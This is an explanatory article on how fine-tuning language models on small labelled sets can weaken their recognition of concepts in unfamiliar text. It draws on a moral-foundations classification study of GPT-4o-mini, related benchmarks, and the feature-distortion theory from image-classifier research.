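# How Fine-Tuning on Small Labelled Sets Can Narrow a Language Model's Grasp of Concepts

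## Fine-tuning, prompting and how a grasp of a concept is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text. It is often used to classify other text, such as by whether a post is hateful, whether a message contains a threat, or which moral values an argument appeals to. The two main ways to get a model to do this are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting puts a description of the task into the model's input and doesn't change the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples, which changes the numerical weights that determine its outputs. Fine-tuning usually improves results on text like the examples, but it sometimes makes the model worse on other text than it was before fine-tuning, and the drop can be largest for rare or subtle categories.

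A model's grasp of a concept is its ability to recognise instances across wordings, sources and label schemes, and fine-tuning can narrow it. In an invented example, a short story describes a lighthouse keeper who accepts money from a rival fleet and leaves the lamp dark on the night his brother's boat is due. The words "traitor" and "betray" never appear, but a current model will very likely answer yes when asked whether the story involves betrayal. The model is then fine-tuned on 50 tweets, each labelled 1 if it concerns betrayal and 0 if it doesn't, and most of the 1s are about politicians who crossed party lines. The model gets better at labelling tweets. If it is then tested on the lighthouse story and a few hundred others, and misses betrayals it recognised before, the training has narrowed its grasp of the concept. *MoVa*, a study of moral classification by Chen, Sun and colleagues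 (2025), reports a similar experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, in which fine-tuning on 50 or 300 examples often lowered the model's scores on new kinds of text.

### From pretraining to a label

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides the training of a modern language model into four stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) over an enormous corpus, and its weights are corrected slightly after each error. This teaches it a good deal about concepts. For example, a model is better at continuing "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" if it has learned that all three are flowers. In instruction training, the model then learns from many instructions paired with suitable responses. The third stage trains it to favour responses that people prefer, and the fourth rewards it for correct answers to problems whose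 solutions can be checked.

Jurafsky and Martin call the product of the first stage the base model, which is the usual meaning of the term. That makes "base model" a poor name for whatever existed just before someone fine-tuned on 50 tweets. GPT-4o-mini already followed instructions when Chen and colleagues began, so it was no base model. "Starting model" covers both cases: the model as it stood before the task fine-tuning in question, with or without instruction training. The distinction has practical weight, because a model fresh from pretraining may answer a prompt badly through not following the instruction, even where it could tell betrayal from loyalty perfectly well. (Instruction training also goes by the name "supervised fine-tuning". "Fine-tuning" on its own means training for the labelling task.)

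Prompting works because an answer is a likely continuation of a question. For classification, researchers can read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the label words. Chen and colleagues used the tokens "1" and "0" and rescaled their two probabilities to sum to one. If the model puts 0.60 on "1", 0.20 on "0" and the rest elsewhere, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Behind each probability lies a logit, the raw score for that output. With $z_1$ and $z_0$ for the two logits, the rescaled score is

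$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_0)}}$$

so only the gap between the logits matters.

In-context learning is prompting that includes worked examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, distinguished zero-shot prompts (an instruction only), one-shot prompts (one example) and few-shot prompts (typically 10 to 100 examples). They applied "in-context learning" to all three, and left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in pretraining. *The Prompt Report* (2024) observes that practitioners often use the term where a model seems to be learning something new. Input size used to limit the number of examples strictly, since GPT-3's input held only 2,048 tokens. Jurafsky and Martin now put input size at tens or hundreds of thousands of words or more, enough for several thousand tweets.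 The same small labelled set can therefore be included in the prompt or used to fine-tune the model.

Putting it into the weights requires a measure of error. The standard one is cross-entropy loss. For one example with true label $y$ (1 or 0) and model score $\hat{y}$,

$$L = -\left[\,y \log \hat{y} + (1 - y)\log(1 - \hat{y})\,\right]$$

Only one of the loss's two terms is nonzero for any given example. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a score of 0.70. If the true label is 1, the loss is −log 0.70, or about 0.36. If the true label is 0, the loss is −log 0.30, or about 1.2. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit gap is $\hat{y} - y$, so its size is thirty times as large for a positive example that the model scores at 0.70 as for one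 that it scores at 0.99. Every term in the average comes from a tweet, so any change in how the model handles stories is a side effect.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses the same loss but freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while thin matrices of width 8 hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many.

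A linear probe changes the model even less, which is to say not at all. It takes the features that the frozen model computes for a text, a list of numbers $h$, and learns a single weighted sum of them:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used above to turn the logit gap into a score. A probe shows whether the features contain information about a category in a form that a simple rule can use, whatever the model itself answers. Chen and colleagues fitted a classifier of this form to much cruder features, the presence or absence of words from a moral dictionary. For loyalty and betrayal, "traitor" received by far the largest weight (2.145, with "solidarity" next at 0.696). Such a word can work as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training set without being part of the concept, but it would not help classify the lighthouse story.

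### What counts as unlike the training set

The usual test of a classifier holds back a random part of the labelled data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, give a compact way to say what this does and doesn't test. Write the distribution of texts $x$ and labels $y$ as

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

where the first factor says which texts turn up and the second how they get their labels. An in-distribution test keeps both factors as they were in training. An out-of-distribution test changes at least one.

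The simplest change is to use texts from a new source, such as stories instead of tweets, and keep the labelling rule the same. This is the cleanest test of whether a model still has the concept, because the standard for a right answer doesn't change.

Suppose a team trains a model to detect care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and then needs to detect liberty as well. A classifier with five fixed outputs has no output for liberty. With a prompted model, the team can just name liberty in the prompt, and a fine-tuned model that still takes prompts can at least attempt the new category.

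Labelling rules can also change, so that the same text gets a different label. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Milder cases are common in moral categories. In one *MoVa* scenario, a person who promised a grandfather to look after his dog discovers an allergy and finds the dog a new home. The annotators called this a breach of duty, but the prompted model did not. Hupkes and colleagues point out that when training and test labels contradict each other, it is unclear which answer should count as good generalisation. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) goes further, stating that no learning system can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs map to labels. A drop in score after such a change is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost anything.

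The technical names for these shifts are used inconsistently, so plain descriptions are safer. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the labelling rule, which others call concept shift, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "label shift" for a change in how common each label is.

Real test sets also tend to differ from the training data in several ways at once. Chen and colleagues trained on tweets and Reddit comments labelled by trained annotators, but two of their test sets consist of rules of thumb, averaging under eight words, labelled by crowdworkers. A fine-tuned model could do badly on these because it has become worse at interpreting short maxims, or because it learned the trained annotators' standard and the crowdworkers used a different one. Comparing it with the starting model on the same test labels helps, but doesn't fully separate these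 explanations, because the starting model was never trained to follow the annotators' standard.

"Out-of-distribution" here is relative to the fine-tuning data. A test story may well have appeared in the pretraining data, which developers seldom publish. Because the starting model and its fine-tuned version share the same pretraining, comparing them is fairer than comparing unrelated models. Memorisation could still affect the comparison, since fine-tuning might disturb a memorised answer too.

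### Scoring the answers

Suppose a model scores ten texts for betrayal. Four involve betrayal and get 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The other six get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags three texts, two correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive: 2/3, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of true positives that the model flags: 2/4, or 0.50.
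- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50), or 0.57. It sits closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average would.
- AUC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counted as half. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The positives win 6, 5, 4.5 and 4 of them, so AUC is 19.5/24, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5.

F1 depends on the threshold, but AUC doesn't. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises F1 to 0.67 and leaves AUC at 0.81. If fine-tuning halved every score, the highest would be 0.45, so the model would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5 and recall would fall to zero. AUC would stay the same because the order of the texts would not change. Anyone who looked only at F1 would conclude that the model had lost the concept, even though a new threshold would restore the earlier results.

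Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the most familiar measure, but it is misleading for rare categories. If 50 of 1,000 texts (5%) involve betrayal, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 950 times, or 95% of the time. A second classifier that flags 60 texts, 30 of them correctly, has the same accuracy, even though it finds 30 of the 50 cases, with an F1 of 0.55, and the first finds none. Categories this rare are common in practice. In a collection of 2,436 ethnographic passages that Chen and colleagues used, most moral categories appear in fewer than 5% of the texts, and fairness in under 1%.

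Rarity also distorts F1 when scores are compared across test sets. A classifier that catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives has a precision of 0.89 when half the texts are positive, but 0.30 when 5% are. Its F1 drops from 0.84 to 0.43. A meaningful comparison therefore tests two models on the same test set, one category at a time. How common each category is can also affect averages across categories. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of sorting email, precision is 0.42 for urgent messages, 0.52 for normal ones and 0.86 for spam. The plain average of the three is 0.60, but pooling all the decisions first gives 0.73 because spam, the largest class, has the most weight.

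### The claim

Write $M_0$ for the starting model and $M_1$ for the same model after fine-tuning on a labelled set. Let $S_c(M, T)$ be the score of a model on test set $T$ for category $c$. The pattern at issue is

$$S_c(M_1, T_{\text{in}}) > S_c(M_0, T_{\text{in}}) \quad\text{but}\quad S_c(M_1, T_{\text{out}}) < S_c(M_0, T_{\text{out}})$$

The claim is that fine-tuning, particularly on a small labelled set, can make a model better at recognising some categories in text like the training set but worse at recognising them in other text, even though it could already recognise them from a prompt. This doesn't mean that fine-tuning always has this effect, or that prompting is the better method overall. The effect also differs from catastrophic forgetting, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes as a network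 losing earlier tasks while it learns new ones. Here, the model gets worse at handling the same concept that the labels teach.

The worry goes back at least to 2020, when Brown and colleagues listed poor out-of-distribution generalisation among the disadvantages of fine-tuning. They suggested that the risk of learning spurious cues grows with the power of the model and the narrowness of the training data, but they did not fine-tune GPT-3 to test this directly. Much of the later work didn't provide a direct test either. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, noted that most studies compared a large prompted model, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, with a much smaller fine-tuned one, such as RoBERTa-large with 350 million. With a 500-fold difference in size, size alone could explain why the prompted model does better.

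In Mosbach and colleagues' own experiment, whether prompting or fine-tuning did better depended on which model sizes were compared. They gave seven OPT models, an open family that Meta released in 2022, 16 examples of a task: deciding whether one sentence implies another. Each model received the examples in its prompt in one condition and as training data in the other. The out-of-distribution test used sentence pairs built so that shared words are a misleading cue. With one of the two training sets they tried, the largest prompted model (30 billion parameters) beat the smallest fine-tuned one (125 million) by 11 percentage points on average. When both methods used a 6.7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning won by 12 points, and when both used the 30-billion model, prompting won by 2.

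This removes model size as a confound, but it is still not quite a test of narrowing. Many of the prompted OPT models did little better on the misleading pairs than a rule that always gives the more common answer, so they had hardly any grasp of the task to lose. A proper test needs a starting model that can already do the task when prompted, and it should use the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. *MoVa* includes a comparison of this kind, using GPT-4o-mini before and after training on 50 to 30,000 labelled examples. It also includes one of the older kind, between prompted GPT-4o-mini and fine-tuned classifiers built on RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa-base is a far smaller model, so this second comparison reveals little about what fine-tuning does to a model's concepts.

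## The moral-classification experiment that compares the two

The before-and-after test of GPT-4o-mini fills only a few paragraphs of a long paper. Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to give social scientists a good prompt for labelling large collections of text.

### Five foundations in one prompt

The categories come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. The theory holds that people everywhere share a few moral intuitions, and that cultures develop and rank them differently. Researchers usually work with five:

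- Care: concern for those who suffer, and condemnation of harm.
- Fairness: justice, equal treatment and honest dealing, as against cheating.
- Loyalty: standing by one's group, as against betraying it.
- Authority: respect for leaders, rules and tradition, as against subverting them.
- Sanctity: keeping the body and sacred things from degradation. Some researchers call it purity.

A text involves a foundation if it either upholds or violates it, so a tribute to a faithful friend and a rant about a traitor both involve loyalty. One text can involve several foundations or none. The model only has to identify which foundations are involved. Whether training on such labels would change the model's own values is a separate question.

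Chen and colleagues list all five foundations in a single prompt and instruct the model to go through them in turn, writing a 1 or a 0 beside each in a fixed template. Compared with the more obvious method of asking about each foundation in a separate request, this raised F1 on Reddit comments from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity.

To find out why, they went back to separate requests but told the model what it had answered for the other four foundations. F1 rose by between 0.09 and 0.29 over plain separate requests, about as much as with the joint prompt. Having already decided on the other foundations seems to help the model decide on each one, which makes sense because foundations tend to occur together (loyalty and sanctity most of all). Adding definitions or worked examples to the joint prompt did not significantly improve the results, and asking for reasons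 before the answer made them worse.

A poor prompt would bias the comparison in favour of fine-tuning. Some earlier evaluations ranked prompted models below fine-tuned ones, but Chen and colleagues point out that the prompts in those evaluations covered only one foundation at a time.

### The training runs

The training texts come from a pool of three existing collections that Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*. The pool has 34,987 tweets on topics such as Black Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy, about 34,000 sentences from news articles, and 17,886 Reddit comments on politics and everyday moral life. Nguyen and colleagues used it to train Mformer, a set of five classifiers built on RoBERTa-base, one for each foundation.

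Chen and colleagues removed every text in Mformer's test sets, which left about 60,000 texts. They then drew samples of 50, 300, 3,000 and 30,000, each with equal numbers of tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. These sizes must be totals, although one sentence in the appendix seems to give them as the numbers for each source. Drawing 30,000 from each source would require 90,000 texts, more than the whole pool, and there were fewer than 18,000 Reddit comments to begin with.

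A fifth of each sample went to validation, so the "50-example" model was trained on 40 texts, about 13 from each source. OpenAI's fine-tuning service set the number of passes through the data and the batch size (how many texts the model processes before each change to its weights).

| Sample | Training texts | Passes | Batch size | Final training loss | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
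| 50 | 40 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.066 |
| 300 | 240 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.089 |
| 3,000 | 2,400 | 3 | 14 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| 30,000 | 24,000 | 1 | 29 | 0.032 | 0.035 |

A training loss of zero with a clearly higher validation loss usually means that a model has memorised its examples. The two small runs show this pattern, while in the two large runs the losses are nearly equal. But the zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because with a batch size of 1, the final training loss may reflect only the last text.

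The runs also differ in their training schedules. At one update per batch, the 300-example model went through 720 updates and the 3,000-example model about 514, so some of the apparent effect of sample size could come from the schedule.

### Results on text from new sources

Chen and colleagues tested the models on four collections that were not in the training data. Two contain short rules of thumb, Social Chemistry with 29,239 and the Moral Integrity Corpus with 11,375. The third has 320 arguments from debate websites. The fourth has vignettes that psychologists wrote, each illustrating one violation, such as a politician using tax money to extend his house.

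Each model has 20 AUC scores, one for each of five foundations on each of four test sets. After training on 50 or 300 examples, the model often did worse than it had with the prompt alone, especially on sanctity and loyalty. With 3,000 examples it improved on care, authority and fairness but still did worse on loyalty and sanctity. With 30,000 it improved on most foundations, but the starting model with a prompt still scored higher than every other method in 12 of the 20 cases.

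Twelve out of 20 is a thin lead, since a fair coin would come up heads at least that often about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues report that the prompted model significantly outperforms Mformer (p < 0.001), but they give no significance test for its comparison with the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, list average AUC scores over the five foundations, which they took from Chen and colleagues:

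| Test set | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | GPT-4o-mini after 30,000 examples | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Arguments | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Vignettes | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

By these figures, fine-tuning on 30,000 examples lowered the model's score by 0.02 to 0.04 on each test set. The figure for arguments is doubtful, because Chen and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model did better than the prompt there. Either way, the differences at 30,000 examples are small. The small samples give better evidence of narrowing, but for these Chen and colleagues plot the scores and describe only the direction of the changes.

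The fine-tuned Mformer scores higher in-distribution than the prompted GPT-4o-mini, averaging 0.89 against 0.77 on tweets, 0.84 against 0.80 on Reddit comments and 0.72 against 0.68 on news. The prompted model scores higher on all four new sources, though only slightly on the arguments. However, these are two different models. A before-and-after comparison needs the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's in-distribution scores, which Fu and Rizoiu mark as not reported. It would be surprising if fine-tuning had not improved the model on text like its training data, and the low validation losses suggest that it did, but this half of the claim about narrowing remains an inference.

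A second benchmark in the paper, ValEval, also compares different models. The models classify whether a passage supports a moral foundation, opposes it or is unrelated to it. On passages from a new source, the prompted GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy, 0.60, ahead of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and CLAVE, a system that combines a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one. On reworded versions of the fine-tuned systems' training passages, prompted GPT-4o-mini and prompted DeepSeek-V3 tied for the highest accuracy, 0.91. On a companion benchmark covering ten human values, such as security and achievement, the fine-tuned systems were more accurate on passages like their training data, but the prompted models were more accurate on new ones, at 0.87.

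Chen and colleagues also tested a category missing from the training data, liberty, which some researchers add to the five foundations. Two of the test sets include labels for it. With liberty named in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 0.97 on the vignettes, with a single error. On the Moral Integrity Corpus, it did about as well as two BERT-type models trained on that corpus. The paper has no liberty scores for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which would have shown whether training on five categories makes the model worse at recognizing a sixth.

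### Are loyalty and sanctity the rare categories?

It is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning hurts rare categories, since loyalty and sanctity have the fewest positive examples overall. These are the percentages of texts that involve each foundation:

| Foundation | Tweets | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 40.6 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| Fairness | 35.9 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Authority | 33.4 | 24.9 | 19.2 |
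| Loyalty | 31.1 | 24.4 | 11.1 |
| Sanctity | 22.3 | 19.9 | 9.8 |

Sanctity fits the idea, as it is the rarest foundation in every column. Loyalty fits less well because it is scarce only on Reddit. It is slightly more common than fairness in the news data and about as common as authority in the tweets.

The comparison with authority is the most informative. With equal numbers from each source, about 22% of the sampled texts involve loyalty and 26% involve authority, so the 3,000-example model saw roughly 530 positive texts for loyalty and 620 for authority. It got worse at recognising loyalty and better at recognising authority, and a difference of 90 examples is unlikely to explain that. None of these categories is as rare as one with 1% positives.

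Unreliable labels might be a better explanation. Nguyen and colleagues counted a tweet or comment as positive for a foundation if just one of the several annotators who read it had marked it. (Chen and colleagues describe a rule of 50% agreement, but their percentages are identical to Nguyen and colleagues', so the looser rule must apply.) The choice of rule has a big effect. *MoralBERT* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) used most of the same Reddit collection but required half of the annotators to agree, and found loyalty in only about 3% of the posts and sanctity in about 2%. So most of the Reddit comments given to GPT-4o-mini as examples of loyalty had probably been marked for it by only a minority of their annotators.

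This explanation doesn't fit authority, which shrinks just as much under the stricter rule, from 19% to about 5%, but is one of the foundations that gained.

The subject matter of the training examples may matter more than their number. The tweet and the news sentence that Mformer scores highest for loyalty both concern political solidarity, and one is about a rally for unity. The vignettes illustrate loyalty differently, for example with a head cheerleader who boos her own school's team, and Mformer tends to misclassify such cases as authority. Its AUC on the vignettes is 0.95 for authority but only 0.75 for loyalty. On the Social Chemistry rules, however, loyalty is one of the foundations it classifies best. The number of training examples alone can't explain why Mformer has trouble with loyalty in one kind of text but not the other.

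### How the scores are read

Some of the reported losses could come from the way Chen and colleagues turned the model's answers into scores. Rescaling the probabilities of "1" and "0" requires both of them, but OpenAI's interface doesn't return the probability of every token. They requested the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If the digit that the model didn't output is missing from those 20, the score becomes exactly 1 or 0.

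Extreme scores can hide differences between texts. Suppose the starting model gives two positive texts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative texts 0.3 and 0.2. Each positive scores above each negative, so AUC is 1. If fine-tuning makes the model so confident that every score moves to the nearer extreme, the positives get 1 and 0, and both negatives get 0. The second positive now ties with both negatives, and each tie counts as half, so AUC drops to 0.75.

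When every score is 0 or 1, AUC reduces to

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{recall} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

where specificity is the share of negatives that the model correctly leaves unflagged. A model that misses half of the positives then can't score above 0.75, even if its logits still rank every positive above every negative. Categories with low recall would lose the most. Those might well include the less common ones, because training on mostly negative labels can also make a model readier to answer 0, which is a problem of calibration.

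There is some evidence that scores saturate. When Chen and colleagues gave the starting model the 30 items of a standard moral questionnaire, the intended foundation scored 1.00 on every item. They recognised this problem with DeepSeek-V3, whose interface produced only zeros and ones, and left that model out of the AUC comparisons.

On the other hand, fine-tuning could make missing digits less common. A model that learns to answer only with 1 or 0 assigns less probability to all other tokens, so the digit it rejects may well stay in the top 20. Saturation is only a possible explanation for the losses, but the paper doesn't rule it out. Counting tied scores before and after fine-tuning would help test it.

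### How far one experiment can go

The before-and-after comparison covers one small model from 2024, and Chen and colleagues report a single fine-tuning run at each training-set size. With 40 training texts, the result depends heavily on which 40 are chosen, and another sample might have included an example with a cheerleader. The researchers ran the prompted model five times and got nearly identical scores, but that shows only that prompting is stable. They estimate that the 50-example run cost $0.33 and the 300-example run $0.63, so repeating both with 20 different samples would have cost about $20.

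Two of the test sets are also small. Fu and Rizoiu's percentages imply that only 16 of the 115 vignettes for the five foundations involve loyalty. With so few positives, an AUC of about 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, which is larger than the average difference between the prompted and the fine-tuned model on the vignettes. Testing both models on the same texts cancels only some of this noise.

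There are far more rules of thumb, but their labels are noisy. Nguyen and colleagues cite a rule that people should temper honesty with compassion. The crowdworkers did not label it as care, so the test counted Mformer's high care score as a mistake. The labelling standards also differed, since at least 60% of about 30 people had to agree on a vignette, while a single annotator could make a tweet positive. A model that has learned the looser standard may lose points on the vignettes for that reason alone.

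Examples of the fine-tuned model's mistakes would help to tell these possibilities apart. Chen and colleagues refer to an error analysis when they write that fine-tuning can hurt on new kinds of text. But all 16 examples in the table compare human labels with the prompted model's answers, and none includes an answer from a fine-tuned model.

### Earlier tests across sources

Researchers knew before 2025 that moral classifiers do poorly on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Preniqi and colleagues describe a study by Siyi Guo and colleagues in which a model trained on tweets did worse on news articles than on another set of tweets. They themselves trained BERT classifiers on Twitter, Reddit and Facebook posts and compared them with GPT-4, which they prompted without examples. On in-distribution posts, their best version had an average F1 of 0.48 and GPT-4 had 0.31. When they trained on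 Twitter and Reddit alone and tested on Facebook posts about vaccination, the two were nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.25.

The results for liberty were mixed. GPT-4 did better on the Facebook posts, with an F1 of 0.39 against 0.19 for classifiers trained on tweets. But on tweets, classifiers trained on the Facebook posts scored almost 0.6, against 0.17 for GPT-4.

Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, found a clearer advantage for fine-tuning. They split the Reddit collection into everyday morality, US politics and French politics, trained RoBERTa-large on one part, tested it on the other two, and compared it with a prompted GPT-3. The fine-tuned model had the higher overall F1 in five of six tests. In the sixth, the model trained on everyday morality scored 0.65 on French politics, against GPT-3's 0.69.

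The overall scores depend heavily on the many comments with no moral content, so the scores for each foundation are more informative. Across 30 comparisons (five foundations in six tests), fine-tuning did better in 24, tied in one and did worse in five. Four of those five were on loyalty, authority and purity, the three least common foundations. The worst result was for authority in comments on French politics, where the model trained on US politics had an F1 of 0.06 and GPT-3 had 0.21. This partly agrees with what Chen and colleagues later found.

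The test was mild, however, because all three parts came from the same website and from annotators following the same instructions. The fine-tuned models could therefore benefit from having learned the annotators' standard. On vignettes and rules of thumb, that advantage may disappear or even become a handicap.

In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) found that fine-tuned DeBERTa and RoBERTa models beat newer prompted models by wide margins. The prompted models assigned fewer moral foundations per text than the human annotators did, even when the instructions encouraged them to find more. Skorski and Landowska take this as a sign that the models lack a nuanced understanding of morality. It could also mean that the models apply a stricter standard than the annotators, because a cautious classifier will seem to miss foundations that generous annotators label,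 even if it understands them.

### A fine-tuned model that comes close

Fu and Rizoiu's 2026 system, CHARM, shows that a fine-tuned model can do nearly as well as Chen and colleagues' prompt on new kinds of text. CHARM is based on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and was trained in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers trained the model with LoRA on 30% of the tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments in Mformer's training data. They added 3,245 tweets in four languages with more detailed labels. Annotators had marked the words that justified each label, whether the tweet showed a virtue or a vice, and whether it was hate speech.

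In the second stage, they froze the model and trained a classifier on top of it, using only the richly labelled tweets. The classifier has three additional sources of information:

- It learns to predict which words the annotators marked and gives those words more weight.
- A dictionary-based tool scores each text on seven kinds of cooperation, such as family, reciprocity and respect for property. The classifier combines these scores with the model's features.
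- The classifier estimates whether the text is hate speech and adjusts the features accordingly.

On three of the four test sets, CHARM's average AUC is about the same as the prompted GPT-4o-mini's: 0.87 for both on arguments, 0.77 against 0.76 on Social Chemistry, and 0.73 against 0.75 on the Moral Integrity Corpus. On the vignettes it scores lower, 0.89 against 0.96. This difference is probably real, because in a separate check CHARM's vignette score had a standard deviation of 0.033 across five splits of the data. Fu and Rizoiu suggest that the training data explains the gap. It consists mostly of concrete, opinionated posts and news, and fine-tuning adapts a model to such text.

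The additions seem to matter. A plain classifier on top of the same first-stage model scored only 0.78 on arguments, 0.69 and 0.68 on the two sets of rules, and 0.82 on the vignettes. It is harder to tell which addition is responsible. Removing the annotators' marked words hardly changes AUC on any of the four sets, although it lowers F1 on the vignettes from 0.67 to 0.60. Removing the cooperation scores lowers AUC to 0.80 on arguments and 0.82 on the vignettes, but raises it by 0.02 on both sets of rules. Fu and Rizoiu write that this second change hurts performance on the rules most, which contradicts their own AUC figures.

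The mix of training sources had a stronger effect than any of the three additions. When Fu and Rizoiu left out the Reddit comments, AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.53 on the vignettes, barely better than guessing, and to 0.59 on arguments. Leaving out the tweets or the news also hurt performance badly. This suggests that a variety of sources protects against narrowing, though such a steep fall after removing one of four sources may also mean that the training is unstable.

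Neither paper tests a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on the four new sources, so CHARM's results don't show that fine-tuning left Llama's grasp of the moral foundations intact. Llama-3.1-8B was also a weak starting model for this task. In Chen and colleagues' test on Reddit comments, it averaged 0.68 when prompted, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.80 and CHARM later reached 0.91. A model that starts this low has more room to improve with labelled data and less performance to lose. When Fu and Rizoiu prompted Qwen-32B-Instruct without examples, it also had a lower AUC than CHARM on all four new sources, although it is four times the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

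## How training changes features the new examples never test

Research on image classifiers offers one explanation of how training on tweets could harm a model's handling of other text. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, called it feature distortion. The usual method at the time was to take a pretrained network, attach a new final layer with random weights to turn features into scores, and train everything on labelled images. This output layer and the features then change together until they fit each other on the training images. But the features change only along directions that those images contain. The features of other images stay the same while the output layer changes, so the two don't fit.

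The alternative was to freeze the network and train only the new output layer, which amounts to fitting a linear probe. This can neither distort nor improve the features.

### An example with two inputs

Kumar and colleagues worked out the theory for a very simple network, which computes features $Bx$ from an input $x$ and multiplies them by output weights $v$. For one training example with label $y$ and squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to the feature weights is

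$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

A training step has no effect on any direction $u$ at right angles to $x$, because the update ends in $x^\top$ and $x^\top u = 0$. With many examples, this is true of any direction at right angles to all of them.

Suppose a model scores betrayal as $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $x_1$ measures signs of betrayal typical of tweets and $x_2$ measures signs typical of stories. The correct score is $x_1 + x_2$. Pretraining set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the features are already right, but the new output weight $v$ starts at 0.5. The only training example is a tweet, $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 0)$, with label 1. The test is a story, $(0, 1)$, whose correct score is also 1.

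Training $v$ alone raises it to 1, and the model then gets both the tweet and the story right.

Now train everything, using gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). Writing $e = vb_1 - 1$ for the error on the tweet,

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2e\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2e\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

Therefore, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$. Together, these conditions give $v \approx 0.83$ and $b_1 \approx 1.20$. The tweet's score is now exactly 1, but the story's is only 0.83, because part of the correction came from raising $b_1$, which doesn't affect the story's score.

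The story's score was 0.5 before training, so full fine-tuning improved it, but by less than the probe would have. The theory compares fine-tuning with a probe rather than with the model's earlier performance, because a network with a random output layer gives no usable answers before training. The probe shows what the pretrained features could already support.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version, in which out-of-distribution error stays above a certain floor throughout training. The floor depends on how wrong the output layer is at the start, which they measure by

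$$\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0^\top v_*)^2 - (v_*^\top v_*)^2\right|$$

where $v_0$ is the starting output layer and $v_*$ the ideal one. To do well outside the training directions, where the features stay fixed, the output layer has to get close to $v_*$. But it can't move that far without the features moving too, and then the model makes errors along the training directions. The result requires good pretrained features and test data with directions that the training data lack.

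Stopping early doesn't help. In the example, $v$ climbs from 0.5 to 0.83 without reaching 1, so the story's score is best at the end of training.

### Ten tests on images

To see whether real networks behave this way, Kumar and colleagues trained on six image collections and tested on ten others. One model learned from sketches and had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. Another learned from satellite images of North America, and the test images showed Africa and Europe. A third saw black bears and sloth bears in training, then brown bears and polar bears. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

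| What was trained | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Everything at once | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

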